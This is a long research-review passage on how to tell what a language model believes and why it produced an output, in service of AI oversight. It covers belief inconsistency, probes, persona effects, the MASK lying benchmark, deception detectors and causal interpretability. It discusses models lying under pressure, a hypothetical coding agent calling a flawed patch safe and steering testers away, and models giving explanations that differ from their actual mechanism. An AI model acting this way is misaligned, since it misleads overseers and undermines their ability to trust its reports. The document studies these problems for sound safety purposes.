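In one session the coding agent called its patch safe, and in another the same network called it unsafe. Language models often contradict themselves like this. Their answers vary partly at random, but also systematically with the wording of a question, the text before it, the role the model is playing and the method researchers use to extract an answer. An overseer who wants to know what the model believed needs either a reason to prefer one answer or a way of describing the model that doesn't require choosing between them.

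### Wording and direction

Two experiments in *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund et al., 2023) made the problem well known. In one, the researchers asked GPT-4, then a leading model, about celebrities and their parents. GPT-4 named the parent 79% of the time when given the celebrity, but named the celebrity only 33% of the time when given the parent. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as her son. In the other, the researchers trained models on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models gave Hawthorne's name no higher a probability than a random name.

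The models could reverse a sentence in the prompt, so the limit applies to facts they recall from their weights. A newer model that reasons in writing might overcome this limit by recalling the parents of one film star after another until it finds a match. Even then, the fact would be much harder to recall from the parent's name than from the star's.

In the second experiment, Xiang Lisa Li and colleagues asked models a question and then asked them whether their own answer was correct. GPT-4's two responses agreed only 76% of the time. An early version of ChatGPT correctly gave 15 as the sum of 7 and 8, but answered "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15.

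Newer models still show a gap between producing and judging. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Such a sentence can be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it, a puzzle known as Moore's paradox. They described situations in which a speaker, Robin, had certain evidence and beliefs, and asked eleven open-weight models and Claude Haiku 5.5 what they could say in her place. Separately, they asked the models which situations Robin could be in if she said a particular sentence.

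The models' answers as speakers conflicted with their answers as listeners. If Robin's evidence showed that a gate was closed but she believed it wasn't, the models in her place would say only that it wasn't closed. As listeners, they accepted that someone in her position could say "The gate is closed, but I don't believe that". Reasoning before answering made such mismatches more frequent. The models seemed to be recalling a rule about the paradox without connecting it to what they would say themselves. The Qwen models and Haiku mentioned the paradox by name in more than 89% of their reasoning. The study is about norms of conversation, so it doesn't show how often a current coding agent would write code that it would reject as a reviewer.

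### Three scores for one fact

Researchers can get conflicting results even from a single question, depending on what they count as the model's answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. Take every pair of a right answer a and a plausible wrong answer ã. A scoring method S then gives the model a mark of

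K = (number of pairs with S(a) > S(ã)) / (number of all pairs)

External scoring methods use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability that it writes the answer or the probability that it responds "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Internal methods can also use the model's activations. Gekhman and colleagues used a linear probe as their internal method, and they say that a model has hidden knowledge if an internal method ranks answers better than every external one.

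One of their questions was which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The table gives the scores from Gemma 2, a nine-billion-parameter model from Google.

| Answer | Right? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" as a checker | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
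| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The model usually answers "BMW" when it generates an answer itself. When asked to check proposed answers, it gives a probability above 90% to each of four answers that cannot all be right. Only the probe ranks both right answers above all the wrong ones.

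The study used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The probe's score was higher than the best external score by 57% for Gemma, 48% for a Mistral model and 14% for a Llama model, an average of 40%. It was 12.5% higher for the larger Qwen3-32B. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. The model's failure to produce these answers limits how useful its hidden knowledge is in practice. Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, but adding the missing right answers to the list would have raised it to 32.0%.

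An advantage of this definition is that anyone can compute the mark. But a model can rank an answer first without believing it. The probe gives "Volvo Buses" a probability of only 0.465, so even the top answer is rated more likely wrong than right. A perfect mark shows that the activations separate right answers from wrong ones once somebody has listed them, but the model may not be able to produce the right answer without the list.

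### What the model has just read

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) recorded models' positions before and after long interactions. In one experiment, two models debated moral dilemmas and whether to comply with risky requests. After ten rounds, GPT-5's stated positions had shifted in 54.7% of cases. They shifted in 72.7% of cases when the other model tried, one-sidedly, to persuade it with information. In another experiment, models read up to 80,000 words by political authors and thinkers. Grok 4's positions on political questions shifted in 27.2% of cases after it read texts from the opposing side. Shifts were smaller when the models chose their own reading, and GPT-5's stated positions shifted in only 1.7% of cases after it researched a topic on the web.

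The researchers also gave the models tasks in which the choice of a tool implied a position, such as booking a vegan restaurant. The models' statements and actions did not always change together. After the debates, Claude Sonnet 4's statements had shifted in 24.9% of cases and its actions in 40.0%. In the persuasion experiments, statements changed within the first few rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation continued. An overseer who stopped such a conversation halfway could therefore find that the model endorsed one position and acted on another.

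A change of position isn't necessarily a defect, since these questions have no agreed answers and we expect reasonable people to change their minds when they hear a good argument. GPT-5 may have formed a new belief each time, in which case its belief at each point is well defined. Or it may have started to go along with the other speaker. The experiment measured statements and actions, which could look the same in both cases.

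There is also a simpler way for earlier text to affect an answer. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, placed a sentence such as "Tokyo is part of France" before a question about which country Tokyo is in. They then measured how much more likely the model became to repeat the sentence:

effect = average log p(word | sentence and question) − average log p(word | question alone)

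In tests on 26 models, inserting a sentence into the prompt made the model more likely to give that sentence as its answer, even when it was false, such as "Tokyo is in France." This effect was smaller in larger models, although the inserted text changed the probability of other answers more. Switching off 2% to 4% of the attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from earlier words to later ones, reduced the repetition without harming performance. This suggests that a small copying mechanism was probably competing with what the models had stored, and that they had not come to believe that Tokyo is in France.

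A coding agent's context contains many sentences that could have this effect. If a request describes a patch as a "safe, low-risk change", the agent may become more likely to write "safe" in its report, whether or not it has any view about the code. The agent's own earlier text is also part of the context, so a hasty remark in its plan could make it more likely to repeat that remark at the end.

### The network and its characters

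When a language model plays a conspiracy theorist, it is natural to attribute the false beliefs to the character rather than the network. The polite assistant that answers ordinary questions is also a character, which developers have trained the network to play by default. "What the model knows" could therefore mean either what the network has stored or what the assistant takes to be true.

Shah and colleagues mention this problem in discussing methods that look for a model's knowledge without human labels. Such methods have no guaranteed way to distinguish the model's actual knowledge from that of a "simulated entity". Alice's opinions caused the same difficulty in the film-review experiments, except that now the model is speaking as Alice.

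Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid the problem in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* by defining beliefs as traits of the character, which researchers can measure from behaviour alone. A model has a trait to the extent that its behaviour shows the trait consistently across a given set of inputs. They call a trait *stationary* if it stays the same during a conversation and *reflective* if it mirrors what the model has already done in that conversation. Truthfulness was stationary in some contexts and reflective in others. Where it was reflective, a model that had given false answers could go on giving them. On this approach, a question about a model's beliefs has an answer only relative to a set of inputs that someone has to choose.

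A prompt can also change what a character believes about itself. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. They later told it that it could stop role-playing and asked it to describe itself. Gemini rarely went back to calling itself Gemini after the plain statement that it was Qwen, though it almost always did after prompts that cast it in an obviously fictional role. The instruction "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same lasting effect, so simple obedience does not explain the result well. Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain statement had probably changed Gemini's belief.

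It would be reasonable for a model to believe the description of itself in the instructions at the start of a conversation, because it has no memories of its training to consult and such instructions are usually reliable. Without those instructions, the same network identifies itself as Gemini. We can describe this without contradiction by saying that the network has stored one fact and the character believes another.

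Treating the character as the knower makes beliefs more consistent, but it can excuse errors that the network had the information to avoid. Suppose the coding agent's instructions begin "You are a junior developer", and it leaves a hole in the patch that a junior developer might miss. The character has made an honest mistake, but the network may have represented the hole while playing someone who would not notice it, and an overseer would want to know that. DeepMind's definition of an intrinsic reason applies to the network rather than the character, since it counts anything that a probe could find in the activations.

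### Agents with separate contexts

Companies often divide a large task among several agents. The agents may run on the same weights, but each has its own context, so one may know something the others don't. In their discussion of mistakes, Shah and colleagues warn that an agent working on a small part of a problem may not know the purpose of the whole, and an agent that combines the parts may not know how the others produced them. They compare this to the 1986 Challenger disaster, in which senior managers did not take engineers' concerns about the space shuttle seriously enough.

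Suppose two agents each edit a different one of the two files that handle text typed by visitors. As before, exactly one of the files should clean the text. Each agent adds the cleaning step to its own file without seeing the other's work, so the program garbles names such as O'Brien. Neither agent has enough information to tell that the patch is faulty, but anyone with both contexts could work it out at once. Logicians use the term *distributed knowledge* for what a group would know if its members pooled their information, as distinct from what each member knows.

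It is unclear which of these the parity standard requires when a team produces the output. If the overseer needs only what each agent knew about its own part, the standard can be met without anyone noticing the fault, and a team could avoid responsibility by dividing its work finely enough. If the overseer needs everything the team could have inferred together, the demand is similar to that of an unlimited probe, because the agents never combined the facts. A company could settle the matter by making one agent responsible for the final patch and sending it all the relevant information, but that would be a decision about how to organise the work and wouldn't show what the team had believed.

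Teams make oversight easier in one way. If the agents communicate only through messages and files, an overseer can read these to find out which agent received which fact. Nobody can yet trace information through a network's layers as easily.

Conflicting answers in different contexts also affect debate, DeepMind's preferred form of amplified oversight. A dishonest debater might call a statement true in one line of argument and false in another. Shah and colleagues describe a remedy called cross-examination, in which a debater can erase its opponent's memory of the debate and ask the opponent whether the statement is true. The answer then counts as a commitment in the main debate. This works well against a debater that changes its story on purpose, but an honest model whose answers depend on the preceding text could also contradict itself and lose.

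### Measuring lies without assuming a belief

A benchmark for lying has to allow for models that have no stable belief. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, wrote 1,500 situations in which a model had a motive to state something false, such as defending an employer. For most situations, they also asked the model about the same fact three times in a neutral way, and for yes-no facts they added two indirect questions. If all the answers agreed, they took the shared answer as the model's belief and counted a contradicting statement under pressure as a lie. If the neutral answers disagreed or showed a lack of knowledge, they recorded "no belief" and did not count any statement the model made under pressure as a lie.

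The published results count cases of no belief together with evasions and refusals, so they give only an upper limit on how often a model lacks a belief. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a good model from early 2025, had a belief that matched the truth in 82.2% of examples, so it can have lacked one in at most 17.8%. A one-billion-parameter Llama model was honest in 13.9% of examples and lied in 13.1%, so it may have had no belief in up to 73.0%. Larger models passed the consistency checks more often, so by this test they are more likely to have definite beliefs.

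This rule is sensible, but it gives better scores to inconsistent models. The small Llama model had the lowest rate of lying of all the models tested, largely because it rarely had a belief to contradict. Ren and colleagues therefore also calculated scores that leave out examples with no belief. On these scores, larger models still lied more often, though the relationship was weaker. If a developer trained a model to improve the original score, the model could do so by answering neutral questions less consistently.

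The rule also assumes that the model keeps its belief when the pressure begins. The researchers tried to ensure this by excluding prompts that claimed to present new evidence. After GPT-4o had answered under pressure, they also asked it to step out of its role and report whether it had lied. Its reports agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases. This is good evidence that the labels track a difference the model can recognise, but the model might only be reporting that a character it played had lied, as a novelist could about a character in her novel.

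Smith and colleagues think that models are often writing something like fiction. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether a secure facility has been breached. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply included stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice. When the researchers asked models whether they would expect such prompts in real use, newer and larger models found most of the MASK prompts implausible. Gemini most often guessed that an AI researcher had written them. If a model treats its reply as a story, it isn't trying to make anyone believe a falsehood. However, the question about realism may have raised a possibility that the model had not considered while answering.

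### The labels a deception detector needs

Many safety researchers hope to build a deception detector, a method that warns when an AI system is deliberately trying to mislead people. Testing one requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues use the cases above to argue that nobody has enough such examples, mainly because it is hard to establish what a model believes.

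The deception at issue is strategic. A poker player who bluffs does so because of what the opponent will think, and would act differently against an opponent who had seen the cards. A stick insect misleads birds without planning to. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed to go out simply because whining has led to play in the garden before. One could test whether the dog has a plan by checking whether it stops when its owner is clearly sceptical. For a language model, researchers would similarly have to vary what the model believes about the situation and see whether its behaviour changes as a plan would predict.

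Changing a model's prompt may unintentionally give it new information, change its belief about the fact in question or lead it to play a role. Asking the model directly is often enough to find out what it believes, provided its answer stays the same when the question is reworded. But if the model is keeping up a lie in the present conversation, its answers there are not evidence of what it believes. Researchers then have to rely on its answers in another conversation, where its belief may be different. This makes the method least reliable when the model is lying, which is when researchers need labels for its beliefs.

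Knowing what an animal wants helps observers infer what it believes. A dog that stares at unattended food almost certainly wants it, so its behaviour reveals something about its beliefs. Nobody has comparable knowledge of what language models want. If a model only talks, observers also can't compare what it says with what it does. As in the example of the cautious patch reviewer, they know neither its beliefs nor its desires.

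Smith and colleagues consider several ways round the problem. Researchers could look for statements that the model believes to be false, whether or not it means to mislead anyone, but they would still need to know its beliefs. They could implant a belief by further training, but would then have to check that the model had adopted it. They could also use cases in which the model writes in its reasoning that it intends to deceive. Such cases are usually clear to label, and Smith and colleagues consider the labels sound for current models, but a detector might learn to recognise only deception that the model puts into words.

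Studying agents that act may be the most promising option. If a coding agent reports that its patch is safe but steers testers away from the login page, its actions contradict its words. Real cases are less clear, because an agent could avoid the login page for many reasons. A contradiction between two contexts is poor evidence of a lie unless something else indicates that the belief stayed the same, though this does not show that models have no definite beliefs.

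### Fragmented knowledge

People also have beliefs that conflict across situations. In a 1982 paper, the philosopher David Lewis recalled that he had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs cannot all be true, but Lewis did not believe everything that follows from a contradiction. His beliefs were divided into fragments that guided him on different occasions, and he never used all three at once. This view of the mind is called *fragmentation*.

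What people can recall also depends on the situation. Many people cannot think of an English word that ends in "-mt", but they immediately agree that "dreamt" is one. It would be misleading to say simply that they know this or that they don't. The philosophers Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo propose describing a mind by the information available to it for each purpose. An *access table* has a row for each situation, listing the information the person can use there.

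The table below does this for the coding agent. The first three rows repeat the original example, and the others are invented but resemble findings about real models.

| Setting | Task | What happens to the information that the patch is open to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original session, writing the code | Choose the next line | The agent leaves the hole in |
| Original session, writing the report | Describe the patch | The agent writes "safe" |
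| Fresh session | Review the patch for security | The model answers "unsafe" and points to the line |
| Fresh session, after ten rounds with a model that defends the patch | Review the patch for security | The model answers "safe" |
| Fresh session, in the role of a junior developer | Comment on the patch | The model does not mention the hole |
| Survey | Predict whether it would submit code with such a hole | The model answers "no" |
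| Another agent, with only the test results | Approve the release | The information is not available |

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that a model can predict its own behavior only if it knows, while answering the survey, how it would act in the situation described. To find out, it would have to simulate itself with an agent's tools and instructions in a representative range of cases. The model's "no" in the survey row may therefore be sincere and still poorly predict the code it writes.

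A description like this removes the apparent contradiction. Different information guides the model in different rows, so we don't need to decide whether it really believes that the patch is safe. On the third account of the coding agent, the information was available for reviewing but not for writing. This is then a definite claim about the model, not a failure to find its belief. Access tables drop the uniformity that Herrmann and Levinstein require of beliefs, but they keep the connection between belief and use.

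People and models differ in how long a correction lasts. Once Lewis noticed that his beliefs about Princeton conflicted, he could correct them for good. If someone shows the coding agent its own review, it can correct its report in that session, but the next session starts with the same fragments unless the developers change the weights or give the model a lasting memory.

The table is hard to fill in because its entries should describe the information the model could use, while the overseer sees only what the model did. The agent might write "safe" because it had no access to the flaw, or because it had full access and chose to hide it. These two cases, an error and a lie, call for different entries in the second row, but the overseer can't use the table to determine which one occurred.

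It is also unclear how finely to divide the rows. Liu and Chu's results suggest that a single added sentence can change an answer, and slightly different wording can too. A table with a row for every possible prompt would only record the model's behaviour without explaining it. If the rows are few and broad, such as "writing" and "reviewing", some entries will be wrong for particular prompts. A useful table has to group prompts that produce similar behaviour, and several groupings may predict that behaviour about equally well.

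How serious this is depends on how fragmented models are in practice. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a single underlying belief state can account for a model's different outputs. The inferred beliefs were useful for predicting outputs even on subjects and kinds of decision that weren't used to infer them. The study concludes that it can be useful to attribute beliefs to language models, though these may work differently from human beliefs. Many rows of an access table may therefore share an entry, in which case a single belief summarizes them well. But a summary that is usually right is less helpful to an overseer who is worried about one particular patch.

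### What the model knew when it produced the output

A defender of DeepMind's standard can reply that most of these conflicts are irrelevant, because informed oversight concerns what the AI knew "when producing its output". The coding agent produced its report in one session, with one context and one sequence of activations. What the same weights would have done in another conversation is a separate matter, just as a witness may testify honestly even if she would have remembered more under hypnosis.

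This reply excludes the last five rows of the table. The fresh reviews, the junior developer, the survey and the other agent all involve different activations from the ones behind the report. It also excludes the shifts that Geng and colleagues measured, because a model that changes its position during a debate can have one definite belief before it and another after it. Even the most striking cases of hidden knowledge are excluded. When a model fails to produce an answer in 1,000 attempts, the activations that mark the answer as correct arise only after a researcher has supplied it, so they may not have existed when the model wrote "BMW".

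The restriction makes it harder to investigate what a model knew, because one of the main ways to do so is to ask again in another context. The overseer would have to treat the fresh review as indirect evidence about the original session, with no general rule for how much weight to give it. The restriction is also hard to reconcile with DeepMind's inclusion of rules of thumb built in by training, which are present in every session whether or not they show up in the activations for a particular output.

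Some conflicts remain even within one run. An agent may work on a patch for hours, and its activations change with every word it reads or writes. Early on, it might open a file showing that the database accepts raw commands. If it writes the word "safe" in its report several hundred steps later, the file's text may still be in its context but have no noticeable effect on the activations that produce that word. Whether the agent knew about the danger "when producing its output" then depends on whether "output" means that word, the report or the entire piece of work.

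The same prompt can also lead to different answers because a language model usually draws each word at random from the probabilities it has computed. When Ren and colleagues ran each MASK prompt once, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of examples. When they ran each prompt ten times, it lied at least once in 42.1% of examples. For each prompt, the network was in the same state before the first word in all ten runs, so any belief it had at that point was also the same. The overseer therefore cannot determine that belief from one sampled answer.

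The activations within a run can also conflict with the answer or with each other. "BMW" was the answer the model was most likely to write, but the probe gave it a 0.024 probability of being correct, so something in the activations after such an answer would have indicated that it was probably wrong. Truth directions can differ between layers, so two probes applied to the same run may give conflicting results. If the agent is playing a role, what the network represents about the patch may also differ from what the character believes when the report appears.

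A model's written reasoning sometimes contains knowledge that conflicts with its final answer. Meta tested one of its coding models on MASK for its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). The model scored as more honest when the judge saw its reasoning as well as its final answer, because the reasoning often contained knowledge or doubts that the answer left out. The answer still matched the conclusion of the reasoning in about 98% of tasks, so in some runs the model seems to have noted what it knew and then reasoned its way to a different statement. It is natural to say that the model knew better in those runs.

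In other runs, the reasoning did not mention any conflict between honesty and the user's instructions, and the model usually gave a dishonest answer. Instructing the model to state its true knowledge and discuss any conflict before answering raised the honesty score from 44.8% to 56.8%. But Meta's researchers could not tell why the conflict had been missing from the original reasoning. The model may have been ignoring its knowledge without writing this down, or it may never have learned to notice that the two goals conflicted.

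## Reasons: which of the things it knows produced the output

The coding agent may have written "safe" because of what it knew about the code, because of the wording of the request, or because of habits it had learned from thousands of similar reports. To meet the parity standard, an overseer has to find out which of these mattered.

### Removing a factor

Under the obvious counterfactual test, a factor was a reason for an output if the output would have been different without it. Researchers can apply the test to a network by changing one thing in the prompt or the activations and running the network again. If they delete the phrase "low-risk change" from the request and the agent still writes "safe", the phrase apparently wasn't a reason.

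When a test removes a factor, the result can depend on what replaces it. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave a small language model ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers, and picked out the twelve neurons (single numbers among the activations) that seemed to matter most. Setting all twelve to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to twelve random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz replaced the twelve values with those the same neurons take on other capital questions, the preference hardly changed. The neurons had nearly the same values on every question, so the model depended on them as a constant signal that wasn't specific to any one capital. An overseer usually wants the second test, because it measures what made the model answer "Paris" rather than "Stockholm", whereas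 setting neurons to zero partly measures what the model needs in order to answer at all.

### Two grounds for refusing a loan

The counterfactual test fails completely when an output has two sufficient grounds. Shah and colleagues' example of a biased loan model can be extended to show this. Suppose the model refuses a loan if the applicant's debts are too high (D = 1) or if the applicant belongs to a certain ethnic group (G = 1):

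refusal = D ∨ G

where ∨ means "or". Now someone applies who has high debts and belongs to the group. If researchers lower the debts, the model still refuses, and if they change the group instead, it still refuses. By the counterfactual test, neither was a reason and the refusal had no reasons at all. A developer could use this test to clear a discriminatory model whenever the applicant also had high debts.

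Running the test in the other direction helps. Researchers can start with an applicant whom the model approves, add each ground for refusal separately, and find that each leads to a refusal. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives a general version of this point, which it credits to Heimersheim and Nanda. If any one of several parallel components is enough for a result, disrupting them one at a time reveals none of them, but restoring them one at a time reveals them all. If the components work in series and the result needs every one, disrupting them one at a time reveals them, but restoring them one at a time doesn't. Researchers who don't yet know how a network is arranged therefore have to try both.

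There is a more general repair in the theory of *actual causation*, which deals with what caused a particular event. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed the best-known account in the early 2000s, and Halpern revised it in 2015. In the revised version, a set of factors caused an outcome if three conditions hold:

- The factors and the outcome both occurred.
- Changing the factors would have changed the outcome, if one holds some other variables (possibly none) at the values they actually had.
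- No smaller part of the set meets the second condition.

For the loan, D and G together meet these conditions, since the model approves the applicant if both change but not if only one does. The pair is therefore the cause, and each ground is part of it. The original version also allowed investigators to set other variables to values they didn't actually have. With G set to 0, the refusal depends on D, so D counts as a cause by itself, and likewise G. Both versions put the applicant's ethnic group on the overseer's list. In 2004, Hana Chockler and Halpern added a measure of degree. A factor's responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on it. Here k is 1 for both debts and group, so each has a responsibility of 1/2.

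Holding other variables fixed matters when one ground pre-empts the other. Suppose another lender's model checks debts first and considers the applicant's group only if the debts are acceptable. Let C be 1 if the check on the group leads to a refusal:

C = G ∧ ¬D

refusal = D ∨ C

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". This model refuses exactly the same people as the other one. But when our applicant applied, the check on the group never took place, so C was 0. If we hold C at 0 and lower the debts, the model approves the loan. The debts alone were therefore the cause, and the applicant's group played no part in this refusal, although the same rule discriminates against other people.

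Nobody could tell these two models apart from a record of their decisions, yet their reasons for this refusal differ. So the repaired test gives a definite answer only after someone has described what happens inside the model, including its variables and how each depends on the others. A conventional program's code provides this description, but for a neural network researchers have to find it.

### Can a network act on one belief and not another?

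In 1990, the philosophers William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that for some networks no such description exists in terms of beliefs. One of their examples resembles the loan. Alice wants to talk to her research assistant and to send some e-mail, and believes she can do both at her office. Either desire would have been enough to make her go, but common sense allows that on this occasion she went only because she wanted to see her assistant. This makes sense only if beliefs and desires are separate states, so that one can cause an action while another plays no part. Ramsey, Stich and Garon called this assumption *propositional modularity*.

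They then trained a small network to judge whether sixteen statements, such as "dogs have fur", were true. It had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Every judgement passed through the same four hidden units, and each weight helped to store many statements. They trained another network on the same statements plus one more, "fish have eggs". Its weights were different throughout, and the two networks shared no recognisable part that could be the belief that dogs have fur. They argued that it makes no sense to ask which stored statement caused a particular answer. They concluded that if human minds work like this, people don't have beliefs as common sense understands them. A similar argument would threaten the parity standard, because there would be no separate beliefs for the overseer to identify as reasons.

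The philosopher Andy Clark replied that Ramsey, Stich and Garon had described the network at the wrong level. Even if all the units take part in every answer, the patterns of activation may still fall into meaningful groups, as researchers had found in NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English. Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, argued that a belief could be a geometric property of the weights as a whole, which two networks can share even if no single weight matches. Others distinguished stored beliefs from active ones. A belief might be spread over all the weights when idle and still produce a distinct pattern of activation when the network uses it. Ramsey, Stich and Garon objected that beliefs persist when not in use, whereas activations don't. The objection is fair for belief in general, but it matters less for oversight of a particular output, where the active state is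 the important one.

Dennett replied that talk of beliefs never implied separate inner states. This defends belief against the argument, but it means the overseer's question may have no answer. If Alice's beliefs and desires are only patterns in her behaviour, there may be no fact about which of the two wishes made her go to the office.

Later research on language models has given both sides new evidence. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) gave a model sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", disrupted its processing of the name, and then restored individual activations to see which brought back "Seattle". Restoring activations in the middle layers, at the last word of the name, had a large effect. They could also replace a single fact with another by changing the weights of one layer there. If researchers can change one belief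 without changing related ones, that belief seems to be separate in the sense that Ramsey, Stich and Garon thought impossible in such networks.

However, Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that knowing the layer where this kind of tracing locates a fact is almost no help in predicting which layer is best to edit. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the fact was stored at that spot. Direct edits also did badly in Slocum and colleagues' tests of implanted beliefs. Editing shows that researchers can change a model's output about one subject by editing one place in it, but it does not show that the original belief was a separate part.

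### How a model adds two numbers

The strongest evidence for separate reasons comes from tracing how a model reaches a particular answer. Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They trained a replacement for part of the network in which only a few interpretable features are active at a time. They then graphed which features influenced which on a given prompt, and checked parts of the graph by intervening in the original model.

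For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and then to "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with ones for California made the model answer "Sacramento". It is natural to say that the model answered "Austin" partly because it took Dallas to be in Texas. The graph also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so even this simple answer had more than one route.

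The model added 36 and 59 using two parallel pathways. One estimated the sum at about 92, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ended in 5. Together these gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model developed its own way of calculating during training, and separately learned from human writing how people explain a sum.

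Unlike the two grounds for refusing the loan, these pathways are both needed to produce the answer, so disrupting either one should reveal its role. The only difficulty is that the model's explanation mentions neither. This could matter to an overseer even though the answer is right, because the method the model uses and the one it describes go wrong in different ways. If the rough estimate were 88 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85. The model's answer would then be ten too low, and checking its carrying would not reveal why.

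These graphs describe the replacement model, which only approximates the original, and Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Many explanations for one network

A traced mechanism shows why a network produced an output only if no incompatible mechanism fits the network equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) looked for such competing mechanisms in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds, as when only one of the coding agent's two files cleans the text.

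They first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that give the right answers on their own, and found 85. They could interpret each circuit's units as logic gates in an average of 535.8 ways consistent with the activations, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' steps under intervention. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

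Different algorithms can imply different reasons. Here are two ways to work out whether exactly one file cleans the text:

(a ∨ b) ∧ ¬(a ∧ b)

(a ∧ ¬b) ∨ (¬a ∧ b)

The upper formula has a step that checks whether both files clean the text, and if they do, that step is the reason it rejects the patch. The lower formula has no such step and rejects the patch because its checks for the two acceptable arrangements both fail. An overseer who asked whether the agent had noticed the double cleaning would get a different answer depending on which formula described the network.

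As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. The number fell as networks had to learn more functions at once, up to about four. Large models might therefore have fewer explanations too, since they have a great deal to learn with limited capacity, but Méloux and colleagues couldn't check every possibility in a network of that size.

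Yavuz's work suggests that the problem persists in language models. In a further experiment, models with one to two billion parameters answered questions that took two steps. For example, one question about *The Lion King* had the answer "Scar" but first required identifying the main character, Simba. Yavuz copied the values of twelve neurons from a run in which the answer was "Simba", and this usually made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". In 17 of the 28 cases where copying reversed the model's preference, the twelve neurons included two non-overlapping groups that could each reverse it alone. A researcher who stopped after finding one group would have missed the other, although both may belong to one mechanism and so may not be rival explanations.

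An intervention such as copying activations may also set off a route that was idle in the original run, leading researchers to mistake that route for the reason behind the original output. Similarly, someone might stop Alice from wanting to see her assistant, see her come in to send e-mail instead, and wrongly conclude that e-mail had been her reason all along. *Position* (2026) lists the absence of such dormant routes among the assumptions researchers should state when they make causal claims.

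### When almost any algorithm fits

Researchers have a practically unlimited choice of explanations if they are free enough in how they match an algorithm to a network. The usual test of a match is an *interchange intervention*. For example, the sentence "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm for this task has one inner variable, the order in which the names appear. Researchers run the network on another sentence with the opposite order, copy the part of the activations that supposedly holds this variable into the original run, and check whether the network now outputs "Kristi", as the algorithm predicts.

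A variable may be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore first apply a reversible function, an *alignment map*, that gathers it in one place, and undo the map after the swap. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that if this map can be any reversible function, then every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs the task. Among other things, the proof assumes that different inputs always produce different activations and that every layer can still lead to every output. In their experiments, flexible maps scored almost perfectly even on language models with random weights and on small trained models that couldn't do the task, because the map, like an unlimited probe, could do the computation itself.

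One restriction is to allow only linear maps, which roughly means rotating the activations. With linear maps, the scores rose during training at about the same time as the model learned the task, as one would expect if the scores measured something real. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had found a variable in a large pretrained language model that needed a non-linear map, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do contain such variables. That makes linearity a reasonable assumption, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify it, and even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task.

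Researchers can also require the map to work on new data. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, the map failed. This requirement excludes maps that have only memorised the right swaps, and it doesn't depend on any theory of how networks store information.

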